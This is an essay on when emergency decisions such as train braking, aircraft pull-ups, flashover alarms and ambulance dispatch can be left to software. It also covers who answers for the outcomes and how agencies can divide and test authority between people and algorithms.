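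Suppose a train is travelling at 70 mph, 70 kilometres from an earthquake's source, and the S-wave moves at 3.5 kilometres a second. The shaking will reach the train after 20 seconds. If detection takes 6 seconds, 14 remain, which is about how long a train that loses 3 mph each second needs to slow to 27 mph. If a controller first spent ten seconds confirming the alert, the train would still be doing 58 mph when the shaking arrived, with more than four times the kinetic energy it would have at 27 mph.

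Automatic alerts are sometimes wrong. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened, and the alert reached phones through several channels. USGS (2026) attributes the error to a combination of issues. Staff on watch checked the data after the alert had gone out and then withdrew it, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). Checking every alert first could have stopped this one, but it would also have delayed every genuine alert.

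For a railway, a needless slowdown delays passengers by a few minutes, though sudden braking could make someone fall. A train also brakes for the tenth false alert as it did for the first, whereas people may have stopped responding by then. Every quarter, BART tests its system with passengers on board by simulating an earthquake on a server. These tests check that an alert slows the trains, but they provide little evidence of how well the seismometers distinguish an earthquake from faulty data.

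### Fighter pilots who cannot respond

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, takes over and pulls the aircraft up. According to Defence Blog, the pilot does not have to approve the manoeuvre but can override it.

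A system that waited for approval would not help unconscious pilots, who need it most. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart, after hard turns or similar manoeuvres subjected them to strong g-forces. In one case the software took control at about 2,600 feet. The override is for pilots who are awake and have a reason to continue, such as an error in the stored map.

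The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because it is older. Any such count involves some judgement, because a conscious pilot might have pulled up a moment later without help, though an unconscious one almost certainly would not have.

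These totals leave out needless pull-ups and any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but it helped develop the system, and a count of saves is not enough to confirm a percentage. The saves are still strong evidence that automatic action has kept some pilots alive. A needless pull-up during training usually does little more than interrupt the exercise, but it could do much more harm in combat, which is another reason to keep the override.

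### Why these decisions suited automation

| | Aircraft collision | Earthquake | Ground collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Choose a vertical manoeuvre | Slow the trains | Pull the aircraft up |
| Source of the warning | Transponder signals | Seismometers | Flight data and a terrain map |
| Time available | Usually 15 to 35 seconds | Seconds | Seconds |
| Usual cost of a false alarm | A brief change of altitude | A few minutes' delay | An interrupted manoeuvre |

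None of these systems has to weigh one group of people against another. Each works from measurements that engineers can test repeatedly, in flight or in drills, though the Nevada alert shows that tested sensors can still fail. A short deadline alone would not justify an automatic response. If a false alarm did as much harm as a miss, the response would need to be right more than half the time, and most warnings of rare dangers are false.

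### Deciding before the emergency

People set standing rules in advance for when each of these systems would act. Railway managers can spend months debating how strong an expected earthquake must be before trains slow down, while a driver has only seconds to react. The managers keep authority over the threshold as long as they can review and change it, even though nobody approves each slowdown.

People who have authority over a rule do not decide each case it covers, so the passengers on a particular train never get a human judgement about their own situation. This loss matters a great deal when their situation is unusual, but little when it resembles the others in the ways relevant to the decision.

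Suppose a railway has BART's rule, and a train catches fire in a long tunnel. The driver knows about the smoke and is heading for the exit, two miles away, at 70 mph, when an earthquake alert causes the software to slow the train to 27 mph. The rule is meant to prevent derailments and does not account for a burning train, and the software has no information about the smoke. The passengers will now need 4.4 minutes to get out of the tunnel instead of 1.7.

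A rule with no exceptions would keep the passengers in the smoke for nearly three more minutes. If any driver can cancel the slowdown at will, this driver makes the right decision, but another may cancel it because they are running late, or speed towards a slower train ahead. A better rule would slow every train at once, then let a driver speed up again after giving a reason and hearing from the control centre that the line ahead is clear. This might delay the passengers in the tunnel by 20 seconds, but other trains would still be protected. The railway could later write an exception for fires.

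This compromise works because there is time to correct the action after it starts. At Überlingen there was hardly any time, and one crew's departure from the plan disrupted the other crew's attempt to avoid a collision. How freely people may override a standing rule should depend on whether others rely on everyone following it, and on how often the person overriding it is likely to know something decisive.

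Rules can also fail in situations that their designers did consider. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but it never gave a resolution advisory, which would have told the crew to climb or descend. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) explains that the system does not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. The designers had accepted this limit to reduce nuisance alerts. Pilots are also told not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, so the crew had no instruction from TCAS and were discouraged from improvising a manoeuvre.

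The limit was only one factor in the collision. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), from the US accident investigator, also criticises a helicopter route that passed beneath the airliners' approach path. It says the aviation regulator had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport but did not analyse the data sufficiently or act on it in time. In simulations that Wagner describes, lowering the limit to 300 feet on a newer version of the system cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. A standing rule therefore needs someone with a duty to review near misses and the power to change the setting.

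### Which fireground decisions qualify

Fire services already leave some decisions to devices. A sprinkler opens when heat breaks a glass bulb, and an alarm on a firefighter's breathing equipment sounds when the wearer stops moving. Both tasks are narrow, and a false activation usually does limited harm. Sending an available ambulance could also be automated if a dispatcher can still recall it.

Most of an incident commander's decisions lack these features. Evacuating a town can do serious harm if the fire never arrives, and the commander often has hours of warning. Dividing crews among several fires requires someone to weigh one community against another. Even a smoke alert usually leaves time for a check. If nine in ten of the software's alerts are false and an engine needs half an hour to reach the fire, it is worth taking a minute to check a second camera.

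An alarm that signals a crew to leave a building before flashover is the hardest case. The deadline is as short as in the air and the task looks narrow, but the forecasting models have been trained largely on simulated fires. The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what the crew is doing, so no single alarm setting suits every situation. Suppose being caught in a flashover counts as 100 units of harm. If the building is empty and a needless withdrawal does 2 units of harm, then under the threshold rule the crew should leave when the chance of flashover exceeds 2 ÷ 102, or about 2 per cent. If the crew is about to reach a trapped child and a needless withdrawal does 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50 ÷ 150, or about 33 per cent.

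The crew can report the missing fact before the alarm sounds. The commander could switch the system to a higher threshold when a search begins, as she might now tell a crew how much risk to accept. The alarm should reach the crew and the commander at the same moment, because relaying it through her would use up the crew's spare time. The crew should leave unless its leader has a person within reach, in which case the leader may finish the rescue after saying so by radio. Other crews may have to go in after a crew that stays, so a vague sense that the room seems safe should not be enough reason to stay.

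A fire service should not adopt even this rule based on simulations alone. It could first run the software silently in training buildings and at real fires, and record when the alarm would have sounded and what happened in the room next. Until those records show that the forecasts are reliable, the alarm should go to the crew and the commander as a warning, and they should still decide whether to leave.

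## Who answers for the outcome

If a fire service installs a flashover alarm, a crew will eventually come to harm after obeying or ignoring it, and people will ask who is responsible. Many defenders of human authority start from that question. One of the Philadelphia firefighters wanted the commander to keep the final decision because the commander will answer for what happens.

"Responsible" has several meanings. Suppose software gives a man with chest pain a low priority, a dispatcher accepts it within five seconds, and the man dies before an ambulance arrives. The software's score, the dispatcher's click and the shortage of ambulances are all responsible in the sense that they helped cause his death. The service's managers are answerable for the death, which means they owe the family an explanation and must put right whatever went wrong, even if nobody made a mistake. Someone is blameworthy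 only if they acted worse than they could and should have. Legal liability is what a court can impose, such as compensation or punishment, and it need not match blame. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if none of its staff was careless, and a careless dispatcher may not be liable if the patient recovers.

### The accountability argument

The argument from accountability to human control has three premises and a conclusion:

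1. Someone must answer for decisions that expose people to danger.
2. Only people and institutions can answer for them.
3. It is fair to hold people to account only for what they could control.
4. So a person must have real control over these decisions.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is true of present software, which cannot owe a family an explanation or pay them compensation. But the second premise also mentions institutions, which the conclusion omits. A railway can answer for trains that slow down automatically, because its managers control the threshold. The premises therefore support having someone in control at some point, but they don't require a person to approve each decision.

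Defenders of the stronger conclusion need to add that people in danger are owed an answer from someone who considered their case. This claim has some merit, since a daughter who learns that the software misses 15 in every 100 cardiac arrests, and that her father's was one of them, may feel that nobody thought about him. But a dispatcher who accepted the software's score in five seconds would hardly have considered his case either.

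Institutions also often answer poorly for outcomes. Officials leave their posts, committees spread the blame so that no member bears much of it, and an insurer pays. An agency can reduce this problem by having a named official approve each threshold and explain it publicly when it fails.

Many existing arrangements are hard to reconcile with the third premise. The analyst who has four seconds to approve each smoke alert cannot fairly be blamed for approving a false one. Her agency could give her more time, or it could stop holding her accountable for errors she had no chance to catch. If it does neither, an inquiry can still name her as the person who approved the alert, but the accountability argument does not justify requiring her approval.

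### The responsibility gap

In some cases, perhaps nobody has enough control to satisfy the third premise. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn make this increasingly common. He holds people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and accepts responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

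A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, which costs him money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, and no operator had told it to ignore the 34th floor. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

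One way to deny the gap is to hold people responsible for the earlier decision to install the system. The managers of the Copenhagen ambulance service could have known that their software missed about 15 per cent of cardiac arrests, even if they could not have known which calls it would misjudge. Anyone who installs a system with a known error rate can answer for accepting that rate. This reply works best for systems that developers stop training before use, because the agency can test the same version that its dispatchers will rely on. It works less well for Matthias's lift, whose error rate last month may be a poor guide to this month's, although somebody still chose to install a system that would go on changing.

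Another of Matthias's examples, a program that looks for lung cancer cells where no senior pathologist is available, fits the reply better than he allows. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false positives in return. Matthias holds that the developers cannot justly take responsibility for a false positive if everyone knew the program's limits. They may not deserve blame for it, but they chose how to trade one error against the other and can explain why.

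Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. When nobody was careless, quite possibly nobody deserves blame. This was already true of accidents with ordinary machines, as he acknowledges with the example of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The agency that sent the vehicle still has to explain the loss, so someone can be answerable for an outcome even when nobody is to blame for it.

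He also considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismisses the idea because the program was meant for places without experts and would be unnecessary if an expert were always available. Emergency services do have experts on duty, but when they have no time to check an estimate, the situation is much the same as having no expert there.

### When the nearest operator takes the blame

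After a serious accident, people usually find someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that they blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

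Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After a blockage shut down the reactor, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The automatic system started emergency pumps. The operators believed there was too much water, so they overrode the system and turned the pumps off. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

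Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline, and a presidential commission later wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed. The operators' decision made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known about the blockages for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. The operators made a reasonable inference from the wrong instrument, though someone who looks only at the last decision would see people overruling a machine that was right.

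Technical standards can build this kind of blame into a system. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. The specification for a flashover alarm could have the same flaw. If it requires ten seconds' warning and the alarm gives the commander ten seconds, the manufacturer can say that the product worked, even if that was too little time for any commander to use the warning.

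Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish contrasts this with sudden, highly publicised accidents. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon said that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators took two months to report that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking had been disabled.

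Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that operators sometimes take too much of the blame, but not how often. Still, a fire that kills a crew is the kind of sudden, public accident in which she expects operators to be blamed too much.

### Oversight as an excuse

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that oversight rules can make this worse. He surveyed 41 policies and official documents and found two flaws: people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require, and because the policies rely on this checking, governments feel safe adopting tools they should have rejected. An agency can then praise an algorithm as better than people when it wants to buy it, and point to the people who check it when something goes wrong. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm as objective and precise,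 but called it only a "second opinion" when the public objected.

Green's clearest case comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief called their work sloppy and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and his department used it almost exclusively on Black suspects, although such systems were known to be less accurate on Black faces. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they decided to use the system.

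The 96 per cent figure alone is weaker evidence against the system than it may seem. In the invented example of smoke detection, 92 per cent of alerts were false, but the detector was still useful because an analyst could reject most of them in about a minute. Failing to reject a false smoke alert wastes a crew's time, whereas failing to reject a false match puts an innocent person in a cell. A department that buys a matching system therefore needs a check that catches nearly every error, and its leaders are responsible for making sure that check exists.

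This also weakens Green's recommendation that an agency improve or stop using an algorithm that needs a significant number of human overrides. A flawed tool can be worth having if staff have shown that they can correct it, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did when their tool gave them wrong scores.

Green goes further and claims that oversight rules would reduce the accountability of leaders and vendors even if the oversight worked. This doesn't follow from the rules themselves, because an inquiry can criticise both a detective for a poor investigation and a chief for a poor purchase. EU law already gives separate duties to the companies that develop high-risk systems and the agencies that use them. The danger Green describes is real, but it comes from inquiries that stop once they have found one person to blame.

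His alternative is institutional oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that any proposed human checks work, and then win approval after public review. He does not propose to abolish human checks, and he concedes that better design may improve them, though nobody yet knows by how much. His proposal would suit the purchase of a dispatch system, which takes months, but it cannot help a dispatcher handle a caller unlike any in the tests. A service therefore needs both institutional oversight and human checks.

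### The L'Aquila trial

The best-known attempt to hold people criminally responsible for a risk estimate did not involve AI. Small earthquakes had been shaking the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy, since January 2009, and a laboratory technician was alarming residents with predictions of a large one. On 31 March, the day after a stronger shock, four members of Italy's Major Risks Commission met in the city with other experts and officials. According to the minutes, which the authorities released only after a large earthquake had struck, they concluded that a series of small earthquakes is not a sign of a large one, that nobody can predict earthquakes with certainty, and that the only defence is stronger buildings and better preparation.

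Just before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, gave a television interview. *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk* (Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori, 2019) includes a transcript. He said that there was no danger and that scientists kept telling him the situation was favourable, because the small shocks were releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested a good glass of wine in the meantime, he agreed. The interview aired after the meeting, with no mention that he had recorded it beforehand.

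On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged seven of those at the meeting, including De Bernardinis, with manslaughter. They argued that 29 of the victims would normally have left their homes after the two small shocks that night, but stayed indoors because officials had reassured them. In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for, as Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports.

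An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014. It said they should be judged by how well they had followed the science of the time. The court accepted that official reassurance had kept some victims indoors, but held De Bernardinis alone responsible for it. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, it convicted him over 13 of the 29 deaths and acquitted him over the other 16. The court cut his sentence to two years and, as Mackinnon (2014) reported, suspended it, so he did not go to prison. Italy's Supreme Court upheld the outcome a year later. *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, from the national seismology institute INGV, confirms that this cleared the six for good.

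The prosecutors accused the experts of assessing the risk inadequately and misinforming the public, not of failing to predict the earthquake, as people often remember the case. The final judgment separated the estimate from the reassurance. An expert witness told the appeal court that only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of such series in Italy over 30 years had come before an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. Even at 0.3 per cent, the threshold rule would justify evacuating the city only if a missed evacuation were more than about 330 times as bad as a needless one. But residents could take the much easier precaution of going outside for a few hours after a shock, which is worth doing at a far lower probability. The assurance of "no danger" implied that even this was unnecessary, and none of the conclusions in the minutes supports that assurance.

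The verdict may still have placed too much blame on De Bernardinis alone. *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication* notes that at least two television stations and a newspaper presented his interview as the experts' findings. His superior had ordered the meeting, and the trial judge called it a "media operation". Di Bucci and colleagues, one of whom was among the acquitted experts, add that politicians had never decided what level of earthquake risk was acceptable in the region. But De Bernardinis is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because he had full control over his words.

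Two arguments about the case apply to anyone who supplies or passes on a risk estimate. Ian Main, a seismologist, told Scientific American that the threat of prosecution would discourage experts from giving honest advice. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey agreed with the acquittals but told Physics World that a correct prediction is not a good one if people don't use it correctly, so scientists must take responsibility for how they communicate. Responsibility for communication also matters when software produces the estimate. If an agency's public map turns green whenever the estimated risk is below 1 per cent, residents may well read green as "no danger". Whoever chose the colour is responsible for that reassurance, even though the developer is responsible for the estimate.

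### Two commanders who each lose a crew

Suppose two commanders at similar house fires each have a crew searching upstairs. Software that relies on heat detectors puts the chance of flashover at 1 per cent in both houses. The fire service has told commanders to withdraw crews when the chance is above 2 per cent, so the recommendation in both cases is to stay. The first commander follows the recommendation, the room ignites, and her crew dies. The second sees the smoke darken and orders her crew out, but a staircase collapses and kills them.

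Neither outcome proves that the estimate or the decision was wrong, since a room with a 1 per cent chance of igniting will ignite about once in a hundred times. Blame should depend on what each commander knew and could do. By Bayes' rule, dark smoke justifies withdrawal if it is about twice as common in rooms that are about to ignite as in similar rooms that are not. If it is five times as common, it raises the chance of flashover to about 5 per cent. In that case, the second commander was right to override the software, unless she had reason to distrust the staircase. If the first commander saw the same smoke and ignored it, she made the worse decision, although she can cite the software's estimate in her defence. If she saw nothing unusual, she did nothing wrong, and the fire service has to answer for its threshold and its software.

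An unexplained override arguably deserves more criticism than unexplained compliance where local records show that the software is usually better than the staff, or where others rely on everyone following the system, as at Überlingen. Neither point counts against a commander who had good evidence and whose decision put nobody else at risk.

In practice, people blamed operators at Three Mile Island for intervening and a driver in Arizona for failing to intervene. These cases suggest that blame depends more on how close someone was to the accident than on whether they followed or overrode the machine, but they are not controlled comparisons. The drone experiment described earlier measured how overseers felt about their own role, not how others judged them. To test for a bias against overrides, researchers could give mock jurors a story about a commander, with the same evidence and deaths each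 time, and vary only whether she followed the software.

Such a bias would be dangerous because commanders would anticipate it. Suppose inquiries blame a commander three times as harshly for deaths that follow an override. At a particular fire, she believes that following the software carries a 6 per cent chance of losing the crew and overriding it carries a 3 per cent chance. Counting the blame for a death after compliance as one unit, she can expect

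0.06 × 1 = 0.06 units if she follows the software, and 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 units if she overrides it

Overriding would halve the danger to her crew but increase her expected blame by half. A commander who cared only about blame would follow the software, and three more crews would die, on average, in every hundred such fires. She would override it only when following it was more than three times as dangerous as overriding it. Few commanders are so selfish, but even a conscientious one may lean towards the choice that is easier to defend, especially when she is unsure of her own judgement.

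This defensive compliance is hard to detect because the logs show commanders agreeing with the software, which managers may take as a sign that the software is working well. If compliance were blamed more harshly, commanders would override good estimates to show that they had used their own judgement. An inquiry avoids both problems if it judges commanders by their evidence and reasons, and announces that standard before anyone has to make the decision.

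### What a fair inquiry needs to know

An inquiry can judge a commander's reasons only if it can reconstruct the decision. In *AI in wildfire fighting raises new questions on accountability and decision-making*, Fox (2026) describes advice from TracPlus, a company whose flight records Cal Fire and other agencies use. TracPlus recommends that fire agencies run AI alongside human decisions, keep a clear operational record and use the data to evaluate performance. The advice is sound, although TracPlus has an interest in recommending better records.

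The most important record is the estimate as the commander saw it, including the number or colour, any recommendation, the time it appeared and the age of the data behind it. A log of everything the software received cannot replace this record. At Three Mile Island the automatic system had information about the water level that the operators lacked, so investigators who read only the system's data would not have understood the operators' mistake. The agency should also keep the software version and threshold used that day, because the developer may have changed both by the time an inquiry begins.

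The inquiry then needs to establish how long the commander had to act by recording when the warning reached her, when it would have been too late, and what else she was doing in between. The order of events also mattered at L'Aquila, where De Bernardinis gave his interview before the experts met. Viewers who saw it after the meeting had no way of knowing this, but the appeal court relied on the timing when it separated his responsibility from the experts'.

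Commanders cannot write reports during a fire, but they can give a reason over the radio in a few words, such as "smoke darkening, pulling out". If a commander had only seconds, the lack of a stated reason should not count against her. The service should also record some decisions that ended well, so that inquiries can compare them with those that ended badly. If 40 other commanders kept their crews inside with the same estimate and similar smoke, the inquiry has learned something about training across the service, and it should hesitate before calling one commander reckless for doing the same.

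Investigators will also need records from further up the organisation that show who bought the software, how it performed in tests, who approved the threshold, and how many people were on duty. Some of these records may also matter in court. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that the revised directive includes duties to disclose evidence. The directive also lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though the defendant can rebut the presumption.

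Without these records, investigators will know a great deal about the commander's last ten seconds but very little about the months in which her managers chose the system. They are then likely to find fault with her simply because hers is the only decision they can examine.

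## Assigning authority decision by decision

Managers who buy a system months before an emergency can approve its threshold and also specify which decisions the software may make, which ones a person must make, and how the two should share the rest. For example, an ambulance service could let software choose between two waiting patients but require a person to decide whether to cancel an ambulance already on its way.

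### Letting software settle the cases it is sure of

Managers can let the software decide cases when its confidence passes a set level and have a person decide the rest. Gaube and colleagues point out that anyone who takes over from a system must know enough about the situation to do so safely. A dispatcher who has been discussing two patients with the nurses is better prepared to choose between them than one who must suddenly take over the decision from the software.

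In the Swedish trial of ambulance shortages, the screen marked the recommended patient in red when the software's confidence was high and in orange when it was low. Spangler and colleagues later estimated what would have happened if the software had decided the red cases and dispatchers had still decided the orange ones.

| Who chooses | Sickest patient came first |
|---|---|
| Dispatcher who can see the score (observed) | 68.3% |
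| Software in red cases, dispatcher in orange cases (estimate) | 71.8% |
| Software in all cases (estimate) | 72.2% |

The software alone would have been right in 78.5 per cent of red cases and 67.4 per cent of orange ones. Together, these figures imply that dispatchers were right in about 70 per cent of red cases and 67 per cent of orange ones, so nearly all the accuracy they lost by overriding the score was in the red cases. The formula for joint accuracy implies that when dispatchers overrode a red recommendation, they were right about 44 percentage points less often than the software. For orange recommendations, the gap was about 4 points. The 44-point estimate is based on only about 50 overrides, so it could easily be too high or too low.

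In the orange cases, it hardly mattered who chose. Dispatchers may as well keep authority over those, because they sometimes know a fact that the score leaves out. In the red cases, the service would have gained if dispatchers had followed the software more often, but the colours did not achieve this. Dispatchers followed 81.7 per cent of red recommendations and 80.3 per cent of orange ones, a difference that could easily be chance. A formal division of authority would use the software's confidence without relying on dispatchers to respond to it.

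The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the dispatchers in the orange cases had seen the software's choice, so they were not deciding alone. A service that wanted to try the division would also have to check how much more accurate the software is than the dispatcher, rather than how confident it is. If a caller reports that a man has stopped breathing and turned blue, software and dispatcher may both be right 99 per cent of the time, and handing the case to the software gains almost nothing. The service would gain more by handing over a group of cases in which the software is right 70 per cent of the time and dispatchers 55 per cent.

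### Narrowing the options

Software can also remove poor actions and leave the person to pick from the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a system that does this. An AI agent scores every possible action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. An action stays available if

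its score + a small random boost ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a setting between 0 and 1. If four actions score 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0, a setting of 0.1 normally leaves the person a choice between the top two. At 1 she can choose any action, and at 0 she can usually choose only the AI's favourite.

The designers have to find the best setting of ε by trial. Their algorithm splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tests the midpoint of each half with real players. It discards any interval whose results fall well below the best, halves the rest, and tests the new midpoints more often. The random boost makes results change gradually with ε, so a test at one setting is informative about the settings nearby. Without the boost, a tiny change in ε could suddenly remove an action and change the results sharply.

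Straitouri and colleagues tested the system on a wildfire game with 1,600 people recruited online, who played 16,000 rounds. Each round began with a fire on a ten-by-ten grid of forest. At every turn the player put out one burning square, and the fire then spread at random to some neighbouring squares. Performance was measured roughly by the number of squares lost. At the best setting, players with the system did 29.65 per cent better than players without it and 2.31 per cent better than the AI alone.

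Beating the AI is unusual, because in most experiments where the AI is stronger, people lower its performance. Here they could not, because they couldn't choose an action that the AI rated far below the one it rated highest. But the margin over the AI is small, and some of it may be luck, since the researchers tried about 40 settings and reported the best. They say their method guarantees average results at least as good as the person or the AI alone. This guarantee is less impressive than it sounds, because the settings include both full freedom and almost no freedom, so a well-run search should never do worse than either.

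The researchers call it a toy game and say that high-stakes uses would have to account for safety and fairness. The players also saw the same board as the AI, whereas a commander may know things the software does not. For example, she may know that engineers reinforced a bridge last week, while the software, working from an old map, has removed the road across it from her list of evacuation routes. She should be able to restore an option by giving a reason, although that would be a different system from the one in the experiment. Tuning the system would also be difficult, because the researchers used 400 rounds for each setting and no fire service has that many comparable fires.

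With only two options, narrowing amounts to dividing decisions by the software's confidence. If the software ranks one patient well above the other, it removes the lower-ranked patient and in effect makes the decision. If the two score about the same, both stay on the list and the dispatcher chooses. Narrowing is therefore most useful for decisions with many options, such as where to place crews along a ridge.

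### Comparing arrangements when outcomes are missing

To choose between these arrangements, an agency needs to know how well a person, the software, and the two together would decide. But it usually sees only the outcome of the action someone took. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released without it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed with the statistician Kosuke Imai, that avoids part of this problem by randomising whether the judge sees the software's recommendation. In a hypothetical example, the judge sees the recommendation for 1,000 people and doesn't see it for another 1,000.

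| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 570 | 565 |
| Released, new crime | 180 | 175 |
| Cash bail (outcome if released unknown) | 250 | 260 |

Nobody knows how many of the people required to post bail would have stayed out of trouble if released. But people were assigned to the two groups at random, so the total number of harmless people should be about the same in both. If the judge releases five fewer of them after seeing recommendations, she must have needlessly required bail from five more. If the people she releases also commit five fewer crimes, the total number of mistakes is unchanged. The method gives the difference in mistakes between the two groups even though the number in each remains unknown.

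Software alone is harder to assess because it did not decide the cases of any group. The records show whether bail would have been needless when the software would have required it but the judge released the person, but they do not show whether someone the software would have released would have offended if the judge required bail instead. The researchers in effect calculate the result twice, once assuming that all the people in this second group would have offended if released and once assuming that none would, and report the range between the two. The range is narrow if such cases are rare.

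The researchers applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In some of these cases, judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores calculated from a person's age and criminal history. Judges disagreed with the assessment's recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when they could not see it and in 24 per cent when they could. In 89 of the 943 cases where judges could not see the recommendation, they required bail although the assessment would have recommended release, so the result of following the recommendation was unknown in a fairly small share of cases. The detailed counts are in an earlier, longer version of the paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

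Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. The assessment alone would have required more needless bail than the judges did. For new crime, the results favoured judges over the assessment if needless bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to offend. For new violent crime, that threshold was only 0.35. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, and they did not favour the assessment at any ratio. Llama 3, an openly available language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts, though newer models might do better.

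The researchers also looked for cases in which judges should follow the assessment. The best rule they found was to follow it only when it flagged a risk of violence and its other two scores were fairly high. Even that rule would have cut the error rate by less than half a percentage point in the worst case. The figures are interim and cover about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. They also count bail as needless whenever the person would have behaved if released, which leaves out any other reason a judge may have had. Still, the result is almost the reverse of the Swedish result, in which the software would have done better alone. An agency cannot assume that a division of authority suited to one decision will suit another.

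Some emergency decisions avoid the problem of missing outcomes. Observers can still see whether a room ignites after the crew has left, or whether a fire reaches a village after the residents have gone. Cutting power is more like denying bail, because once the lines are dead nobody can tell whether they would have started a fire.

The method also assumes that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision, and that one case does not affect another. Both assumptions are doubtful in dispatch. A cardiac arrest alert may prompt a dispatcher to give CPR instructions sooner as well as to send an ambulance, and an ambulance sent to one patient may be unavailable for the next.

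### Running the software silently

Before letting software influence decisions, an agency can run it on live cases and hide its output from staff. Researchers in medicine call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes silent trials of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. In earlier tests, the model had given an affected infant a higher score than an unaffected one about 90 per cent of the time. On new patients in the first silent trial, the figure was 50 per cent, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the figure rose to between 85 and 91 per cent in two further silent trials. The bad predictions harmed no patients because no doctor had seen them.

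A silent trial can also expose mistakes in how developers chose their data. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for connecting models to live medical records, gives the example of developers who exclude patients because of facts known only after the prediction. A dispatch model could have the same fault if its developers removed every call that later proved to be a hoax, because the live software would receive hoax calls too.

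Agencies can use the results of silent trials to choose settings. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists selecting risk thresholds and testing how a system fits into daily work among the purposes of such trials. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation of software that moves suspicious chest X-rays up the queue. Evaluators hid the output from radiologists, then used the findings to configure the software and prepare its safety documents.

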